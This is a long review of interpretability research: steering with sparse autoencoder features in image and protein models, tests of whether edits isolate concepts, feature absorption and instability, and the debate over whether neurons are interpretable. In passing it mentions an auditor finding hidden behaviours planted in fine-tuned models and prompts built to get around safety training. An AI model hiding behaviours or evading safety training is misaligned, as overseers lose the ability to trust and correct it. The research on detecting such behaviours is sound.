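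*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) explains that SAeUron multiplies the selected features by negative numbers. A multiplier of −2 changes a feature's activation from 3 to −6, which subtracts three times as much of the feature's direction as ablation would. This larger change may be what removes the concept, as with the biology features that Farrell and colleagues clamped below zero.

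*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) avoids this push by using features only to find the patches that contain the concept. It then replaces the activations in those patches with activations from other patches of the same image. The model produced each replacement itself, although the new arrangement may still be unusual. Success would show that the features detect the concept reliably, but not that their decoder directions control it.

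### Turning up a zinc-finger feature

Protein language models treat a protein as a text whose tokens are amino acids. ESM-2, for example, learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the smallest version of ESM-2 for features that are active on zinc fingers, small structures that hold a zinc ion. They predicted that increasing these features' activations would make the model generate sequences containing zinc fingers.

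Villegas Garcia and Ansuini started from random sequences, edited the model and let it rewrite each sequence 100 times, keeping the version on which the target feature was most active. They did this once for each of 180 combinations of sequence length and edit strength, then searched the results for known zinc-finger patterns. Turning up two features together gave 24 matches, and turning up the stronger of the two alone gave three. The unedited model, a random feature and a random pair gave none. Similarity among the matched sequences averaged 31% and never exceeded 48%, which they take as a sign that the generated sequences were diverse.

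*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026), a later study of the same model, is less encouraging. Hinjos and Urcelay used a different SAE and clamped one feature at a time for four kinds of structure. They predicted each sequence's shape with ESMFold and checked the sequences or their predicted shapes with standard tools.

| Target and measure | No clamp | Clamped to 1 | Clamped to 5 |
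|---|---|---|---|
| Helix, share of amino acids | 54% | 73% | 72% |
| Beta strand, share of amino acids | 0.1% | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| Coiled coil, share of sequences | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Zinc finger, sequences with any partial match | 65% | 82% | 82% |
| Zinc finger, sequences with a complete pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Effects of clamping one feature in ESM-2, from Hinjos and Urcelay. A value of 1 is about the highest that these features reach on real proteins.*

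Only the helix feature worked well. Hinjos and Urcelay say this is because a helix depends mostly on neighbouring amino acids, while the other structures need distant parts of the protein to fit together. The few apparent coiled coils were long single helices that the detection program had misclassified.

The zinc-finger feature was the best detector of the four, with an F1 score of 0.907 out of 1, yet it never produced a complete zinc finger. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) likewise warns that a feature can correlate strongly with a concept without controlling it. Another kind of SAE, which arranges its features in a hierarchy, yielded steerable features more reliably, but these were harder to interpret.

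The zinc-finger results do not directly contradict each other, because the earlier study succeeded mainly with two features at once. The results also depend heavily on whether the check requires a partial or complete match, since 65% of Hinjos and Urcelay's unsteered sequences had a partial match and none had a complete one. For steered sequences, they kept whichever of 100 versions activated the target feature most, but for unsteered ones they kept the last version, so some of the apparent effect could come from the selection instead of the edit.

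Even a sequence with the right pattern may not fold into a stable protein. ESMFold's confidence score for the overall shape stayed below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the problem comes from how the model rewrites sequences. In a separate experiment on natural proteins, repeated rewriting without steering lowered the average score from 0.37–0.65 to 0.23–0.32. Hinjos and Urcelay also trained a second model to pull edited activations back towards natural ones. It did so, but the activations ESM-2 produced from the finished sequences were no more natural than without the correction.

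### From predicted to measured activity

*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* steers ZymCTRL, a model that generates enzymes, towards more active versions of alpha-amylase, which breaks down starch. The researchers clamped features that correlated with high activity to their highest observed values and ablated features that correlated with low activity. A predictor trained on laboratory measurements then estimated the activity of each new sequence relative to a reference enzyme.

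Clamping raised the median prediction from 1.045 to 1.139. Ablation raised it only to 1.051, and adding the average difference between high-activity and low-activity examples raised it to 1.058. Of 45 separate interventions, 11 had a statistically significant effect and only four, all of them clamps, raised the median.

The predictor has a firmer basis than a language model's judgment because it was trained on data from real enzymes. But it may be wrong about sequences unlike its training data, as the segmentation model was about distorted bedrooms. The researchers leave laboratory tests of the steered enzymes to future work, so the gain is still only predicted.

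## Can one component be changed without changing others?

Turning up a feature until doors or zinc fingers appear in the output tests whether an edit has its intended effect. If a network consists of separable parts, the edit should also leave everything else unchanged. Researchers can test this by changing one property of an entity and checking that its other properties stay the same. This test is stricter than checking whether scores on general benchmarks fall, because closely related properties are the hardest to change independently.

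### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for testing this. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

The test is an interchange. While Llama 2 7B reads a prompt about Paris, the researchers replace the components that supposedly hold its country with their values from a sentence about Tokyo. When the prompt asks for the country, the model should now answer "Japan". When it asks which language people in Paris speak, the model should still answer "French". With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, the two scores for an attribute $A$ are

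$$\text{cause} = \Pr\big[\hat{A} = A_{\text{source}}\big], \qquad \text{isolation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\hat{B} = B_{\text{base}}\big]$$

Here $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{B}$ are the model's answers after the edit, and the sum runs over the $n$ other attributes. The overall score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. An edit that did nothing would score close to 100% for isolation and close to 0% for cause, so the baseline is about 50%.

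| Method | How it finds what to edit | Cause | Isolation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Main directions of variation, selected by a classifier | 42.2% | 35.2% | 38.7% |
| SAE | Learned features, selected by a classifier | 23.7% | 81.9% | 52.8% |
| DBM | Coordinates selected for their effect | 61.0% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| DAS | Directions trained for their effect | 73.0% | 51.3% | 62.1% |
| Multi-task DAS | Directions trained for effect and isolation | 57.1% | 89.8% | 73.4% |

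*Results on cities that the methods had not seen in training, from Huang and colleagues.*

The SAE barely beat an edit that does nothing. Its isolation score was high mostly because many of its edits had little effect. Editing the features for language changed the language only 5% of the time. Editing the features for country changed the country 70% of the time, but left the other attributes unchanged in only 40% of cases. Across all five kinds of thing, the SAEs averaged 48.6% and multi-task DAS averaged 60.1%.

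The comparison favours the supervised methods, because DAS trains on the same kind of interchange that the test uses. The SAE features came from unlabelled text, and a classifier then selected those that best detected an attribute, but how well a feature detects an attribute poorly predicts the effect of editing it. Huang and colleagues also replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error could have changed some answers. Multi-task DAS does not isolate a single component either, since for most attributes it worked best with 512 or 2,048 directions in a 4,096-dimensional layer.

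Country and language stayed entangled under all five supervised methods, as did latitude and longitude, whereas language and continent could be separated. This suggests that the entanglement comes partly from the model, not only from the methods. A perfect score on RAVEL might not be desirable, because a model that represented Paris as being in Japan should also place it in Asia, and RAVEL counts that as a failure of isolation.

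### SAEBench and the trouble with its tests

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included a version of RAVEL in a suite of eight tests for SAEs and added two tests based on ablation. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. The researchers find the features that matter most for one class, set them to zero and measure the damage to every classifier. If $D_{ij}$ is the drop in the accuracy of classifier $j$ after they ablate the features for class $i$, the score is

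$$\text{TPP} = \text{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \text{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}$$

If ablating the features for "nurse" lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 2 points, the gap is 18 points. The second test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), is based on Marks and colleagues' repair of the biased profession classifier. It measures how much of a known bias disappears when researchers ablate a small set of features.

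Karvonen and colleagues chose ablation because it is more demanding than steering. Steering a few features can change a behaviour even if many others carry the same concept, but ablation removes the concept only if the researchers have found all the features that carry it. However, both tests apply classifiers to the SAE's output and never run the language model on the edited activation. They therefore measure whether the SAE separates two concepts, not whether the language model does.

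Matryoshka SAEs scored best on RAVEL, TPP and SCR, despite slightly worse reconstruction. Their dictionaries are nested and trained so that the first features must reconstruct the activation without the later ones.

The evidence from TPP and SCR has since become much weaker. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested both on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, to measure how well each SAE had recovered them. With ten ablated features, TPP had no correlation with this measure (−0.03), and SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 ablated features, both scores fell as SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either test.

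RAVEL held up better. Repeated runs on one Gemma Scope SAE averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the Matryoshka SAEs' lead on this test is more credible. However, RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin could not compare its scores with a known right answer. The 0.706 is also not comparable with the SAE scores from 2024, because SAEBench uses a different model and SAE and selects features by training a mask on the effects of the interchange.

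Using *MIB*, a broader benchmark of four tasks and five models, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) again found that DAS was best at locating the variables a model uses. SAE features did no better than "neurons", meaning the coordinates of a hidden vector, which Arora and colleagues showed to be a weak baseline. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial gains for methods that can transform activations nonlinearly instead of only rotating them. Either some variables do not lie along straight directions, or more flexible methods are better at constructing an edit that gives the desired answer.

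### How one feature absorbs another

Part of the difficulty is that SAEs often split a general feature into more specific ones as the dictionary grows, so that "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". Ablating only one of these features leaves half the concept in place, though both are easy to find.

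Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another of the model's dictionaries, at layer 3, one feature seems to detect words that begin with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can spell it. A feature for the word "short" is active instead. Its decoder direction aligns about a fifth as strongly with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but the feature is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream.

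Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. For the word "short", ablating the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

Training produces absorption because of the sparsity term in the loss. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $q$ the direction for whatever is specific to "short", both of length one and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation is $p + q$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both at a value of 1, so the feature activations add up to 2. If the second feature's direction is instead $(p + q)/\sqrt{2}$, that feature can reproduce the activation alone at a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both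 cases and the loss on other S words is the same, so absorption lowers the total loss.

In a simulation with four known features, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Training favors the same absorption wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

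Absorption makes it hard to edit a word's identity and its first letter separately. Ablating the "short" feature removes both. Ablating the "starts with S" feature does nothing on "short", which could lead a researcher to conclude that the model doesn't use that word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. They measured absorption only for first letters, and the true rate there is probably higher because they counted only clear cases in which a single feature takes over.

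### Different starting points, different features

The features in a dictionary also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder vectors or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

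By this rule, two SAEs for Pythia-160M with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had no clear meaning, but some did, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary of features is a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

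In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report higher reproducibility. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These results do not contradict the 30% figure, because they matched features by decoder direction alone and used a smaller model and smaller dictionaries than the Llama ones.

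Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features, which reappear across runs, harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Unstable features are active less often, so they removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. The unstable features were not simply noise, because different runs placed them in much the same region of the activation space but divided it up differently. A simulation produced the same pattern, although this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises in this way.

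In the GPT-2 experiments, more training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs trained with the original sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well than TopK SAEs.

A researcher who has found a feature for some concept should therefore call it "a feature in this dictionary" until it also appears in other dictionaries. This matters most for claims that the feature is the model's only representation of the concept, or that the model lacks a concept because the dictionary has no feature for it. It matters less for the measured effect of an edit, because the model's response to adding a given decoder direction to the residual stream doesn't depend on which training run produced that direction. How much of the direction to add is less certain, since Zhang and colleagues showed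 that the same features can reconstruct an activation equally well with different values.

Two SAEs can separate concepts about equally well while having few features in common, so good scores on separability tests do not establish which features are the right ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Yet RAVEL scores did not rise consistently with more data, and TPP scores hardly changed.

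### Does twice the vector mean twice the concept?

Better SAEs would solve these problems only if concepts correspond to directions, which is the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt tests two parts of this hypothesis as Chris Olah of Anthropic stated it in 2024. "Intensity as scaling" means that a larger multiple of a direction represents more of the same concept. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two concepts together by adding their directions. If $v_1$ stands for negative sentiment and $v_2$ for informal style, then $2v_1$ should make the text more negative, and $v_1 + v_2$ should make it both negative and informal.

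Hewitt's single vector for four tasks violates the first assumption, because changing the vector's strength changes the concept it steers towards. The pair of vectors whose sum steers towards an unrelated task violates the second. This second failure is more troubling for separability, because two edits that each seem free of side effects can together have an effect that neither has alone.

The strongest objection is that Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these properties. An optimizer that can adjust every coordinate of a vector may exploit quirks in later layers that ordinary activations never reach, much as DAS can find hidden pathways. The experiments do not address this, because they test only vectors trained to steer, not directions the model is known to use. Hewitt instead responds by pointing out that trained vectors steer better than differences between average activations,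 and that such averages are odd objects too. But steering well is evidence that a vector controls the model, and Che and Li's experiments showed that a model need not rely on a direction that controls it.

Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. He disputes the stronger claim that linearity is reliable enough for safety work to depend on, and one clear counterexample is stronger evidence against that claim than against the weaker one.

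Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives the objection some support. Shukla used SAEs to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, with four steering methods at five layers. The feature that was supposed to represent the concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. So a vector that steers towards a concept usually differs from the feature named after it. This doesn't show which of the two the model uses, if either. The mismatch could also come from the SAE, which was trained to break down whole activations rather than steering vectors, or from inaccurate feature labels.

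Evidence from neurons and ordinary SAE features is mixed on whether scaling a component changes the intensity of its concept. Ahmad and colleagues measured straight-line responses for true-or-false neurons, which fit this idea, but Ronge and colleagues found a tennis feature that promoted a different sport at low strength, which does not.

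## Can people understand what the components do?

To predict what an edit will do, a researcher needs a correct description of the component. SAEs became popular largely because their features were much easier to describe than neurons. In late 2026, several researchers argued that SAE features no longer have this advantage, and that most neurons in current language models also have a short description.

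### The 2023 case for learned features

Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, then had a human rater score both for interpretability without knowing which was which. The features scored much higher. The median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that used language models to describe neurons found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* but now disagrees with the conclusion many people drew from the project.

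SAEs also helped with image models. Early attempts to reverse-engineer networks focused on the image classifier InceptionV1, where polysemantic neurons were a major obstacle. According to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), SAEs can split some of these neurons into features that each respond to fewer things.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His informal essay from October 2026 presents a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition and that a network's own neurons are the right parts to study.

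Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. If he is right, the original layer was hard to interpret because of its architecture and the weak tools of the time, not because the network had too few neurons.

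Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, the smaller versions should have mixed more of them. Instead, he found that their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. This is a good test of superposition because it creates the neuron shortage that supposedly causes superposition, but it covers only one kind of image classifier.

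Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its roles were unrelated.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, and at the negative pole the neuron adds the reverse of its outgoing vector. These percentages count poles rather than neurons, so a neuron with a different main job at each pole has two main jobs. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

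Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on the depth of the layer, how many weak activations are included, and what counts as a single thing. He included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

### Descriptions that predict a neuron's activity

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. An MLP block in this kind of model contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

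The group first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would lower the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on average. Redundancy among the weak activations can't explain the small effect, because the edit removes them all at once.

To learn what the strong activations do, they then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

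Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A separate judge model had to use these descriptions in several ways:

- It distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It predicted the neuron's activation token by token. In the range of strong activations, these predictions undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
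- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The token-by-token test is stricter than a human rating because vague descriptions lead to poor predictions, and errors count most on tokens where the neuron matters. However, an AI model read the descriptions in these tests, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a person could do with the same descriptions.

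### What a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what neurons add to the residual stream. In one example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" through its negative pole, both when the model recalls the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

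Shone and Dunlap interpret the outgoing vectors with a tool called the J-lens, then test their interpretations with two kinds of edit. The first switches neurons off. Since this removes $h_i v_i$ from the residual stream, the model's output should lose the concept that the neuron supposedly contributed. The second moves a neuron's output to another layer. In outline, the edit removes the contribution at the neuron's own layer $l$ and adds it at layer $l'$:

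$$r^{(l)} \to r^{(l)} - h_i v_i, \qquad r^{(l')} \to r^{(l')} + h_i v_i$$

If the vector means the same thing at both layers, it should promote the same concept after the move. If the layers encoded concepts differently, the moved vector would have a different effect or none.

They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread over many neurons and still be understandable. In the companion study, Shone and Dunlap report that steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

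### What counts as one job?

The "John" neuron promotes one output but responds to at least two kinds of input. Strengthening its negative activation should make the model favour "John", but switching it off to make the model forget a password-cracking program may also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel. A neuron's clear effect on the output is therefore better evidence of what an edit will promote than of what an ablation will damage.

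Input-based descriptions have a different problem, which is that they can be too broad. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that forcing a single description on a polysemantic neuron produces vague generalizations. A broad enough description fits almost any group of texts, so a loose standard could push the share of neurons with "one job" close to 100%. Cammarata would count "diy" and "do it yourself" as one job, and most people would agree, but it is less clear whether "iy" belongs with them.

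A poor tool can also make one job look like several. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The tool had not shown this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Tigges and colleagues accept that the number of concepts depends on where one draws the boundaries between them, and say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their prediction tests are more informative than Cammarata's percentages because they don't require deciding what counts as a single concept. A labelling study that inneratom-ai (2026) announced on 28 November in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* may provide an independent check of the 90% estimate.

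### How much do weak activations matter?

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and their descriptions are most precise in those ranges. Weaker activations are harder to describe. The Titanic neuron, for instance, also activates weakly on stories about other voyages and about steam engines. Cammarata thinks that weak activations mostly occur on related things, but he also doubts that one percentile cutoff should apply to every neuron. Such a cutoff would exclude most of the activity of a neuron that is naturally active on 10% of tokens.

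inneratom-ai, which posts on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the sparsity result holds for other models. For each of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, it measured how many neurons the model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four dense families (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

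| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

*Neurons that dense models must keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, from inneratom-ai.*

In Gemma 3, the share kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the largest of these models kept a much bigger share than the 7.8% in Goodfire's experiment. That experiment also left one component untouched, a shared expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the same rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the required share to 12%.

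Individual neurons could still have clear roles despite these numbers, but explaining everything a model does on one token is harder because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions. Explaining one particular answer can require far fewer. For example, the agreement circuits contained about 200 neurons.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons receive a narrower range of inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

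A small average rise in loss can also hide large changes on rare inputs. If weak activations matter mainly in unusual situations, such as an attempt to get around a model's safety training, they will hardly affect the average.

### What random text makes easy

The 95% accuracy comes from comparing texts that activate a neuron with random ones. EleutherAI, a research group that uses a similar test for SAE features, calls this kind of detection easier than predicting the activation on every token. Random passages seldom resemble the ones that activate a neuron, so a description can be much too broad and still do well. If a neuron activates only on passages about the Titanic, the description "text about ships" would separate those passages from random text almost perfectly, although it would be wrong about most passages that mention ships.

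The figure would also be less informative in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron is active. Among 10,000 passages, the judge flags 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only about 16% of the flagged passages activate the neuron.

A stricter test would use near misses, like the passages about a "copycat killer" and a "catalytic converter" that showed a supposed cat feature was mislabeled in SAEScientist-Bench. Predicting individual activations is also a harder test, though EleutherAI warns that it doesn't always give broad descriptions a low score. If a feature responds to the word "stop" only in some contexts, a simulator that predicts an activation on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. Goodfire's 73% is less affected by this problem because it measures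 how the predictions affect the model instead of a correlation.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a broader concern about test data. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so descriptions should hold up on unusual inputs. The post suggests patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and prompts designed to get around safety training. It also proposes a useful minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

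### What defenders of superposition and SAEs can reply

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In a layer with two neurons, two concepts could have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so the layer can represent both without superposition. Finding neurons that each respond to only one concept also doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network.

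Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. Compression is also more useful in the stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has MLP neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 112 neurons for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors also points to a method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If neurons routinely shared several unrelated functions, one would expect more active parts.

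Her position would explain why neurons can be readable while their connections are not. The direct connection from neuron $i$ to a later neuron $j$ has the strength

$$w_{ij} = v_i \cdot k_j$$

where $v_i$ is the vector that the first neuron writes and $k_j$ is the vector with which the second one reads. When so many vectors share 4,096 dimensions, many of them must overlap, and two neurons can have a strong connection on paper even if they are never active together.

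Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They maintain that neurons are polysemantic, and that even a perfect set of features would have interference weights because the features would still interact through the narrow residual stream. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. A correct description of the components is therefore not enough to work out what the network computes.

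Turner and colleagues also say that neurons contribute to several features in ways that depend on context. This suggests that the 1% figure may be compatible with superposition, since concepts that share a neuron would rarely both matter at once if they rarely occur together. But if a neuron's outgoing vector contained two unrelated concepts, the neuron would write both whenever it was active, and other neurons or later layers would have to cancel the unwanted one. Whether the 1% figure is evidence against superposition therefore depends on whether it measures the content of the vector or only the part that influences the answer.

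A defender of SAEs can also point out that the comparison between 2023 and 2026 changes several things at once. The early ratings come from a one-layer model, while Goodfire used research agents and causal tests to study a much larger model. Better tools might also improve the descriptions of learned features. The fairest comparison would have the same agents run the same tests on neurons and features from a single layer.

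### Training a model to be readable

Some researchers avoid the dispute by training networks that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI trained transformers by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

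The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a given loss when everything else was mean-ablated (fixed at its average activation). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance.

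The quotation-mark circuit is simple enough to describe completely. In the first layer, one neuron detects either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could check the others too. Some, but not all, of the circuit's components had the same meaning throughout the training data.

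Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high enough average as a sign of a list inside another list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one and close it with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

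A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label. But the team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a working day on each.

### Can anyone explain a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether single weights in such models have a short description that holds across all kinds of text. They set each weight to zero in turn and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs meant to identify those places, for example by checking for words such as "called" or "shouted".

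To score a program $f$, they ablate the weight everywhere except where $f$ says it matters. With $\text{CE}_0$ as the normal loss, $\text{CE}_f$ as the loss after this edit and $\Delta\text{CE}$ as the rise in loss when the weight is off everywhere,

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}$$

The inverse score uses the same formula but restores the weight only where $f$ predicts it doesn't matter. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse score is at most 0.25, and $f$ selects no more than half of all positions. For example, if ablating a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it at the selected positions reduces the rise to 0.0002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it at all the other positions instead reduces the rise to 0.0009, the inverse score is 0.1, so the weight meets both score thresholds.

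| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*Share of sampled nonzero weights that pass the test, from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim.*

Sparse training clearly made weights easier to explain, but most nonzero weights failed the strict test even in the sparse models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on loss in those models passed. In Pythia-70M, 12% of weights seemed interpretable on the text used to write the descriptions, but almost none did reliably on other text, which shows why descriptions need to be tested on new text. A neuron combines thousands of weights and can have a clear role even if no single weight does,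 so the low figures for dense models are not evidence that their neurons are uninterpretable.

### The cost in capability

For a model of a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Increasing the total size improves both, but the OpenAI team has struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

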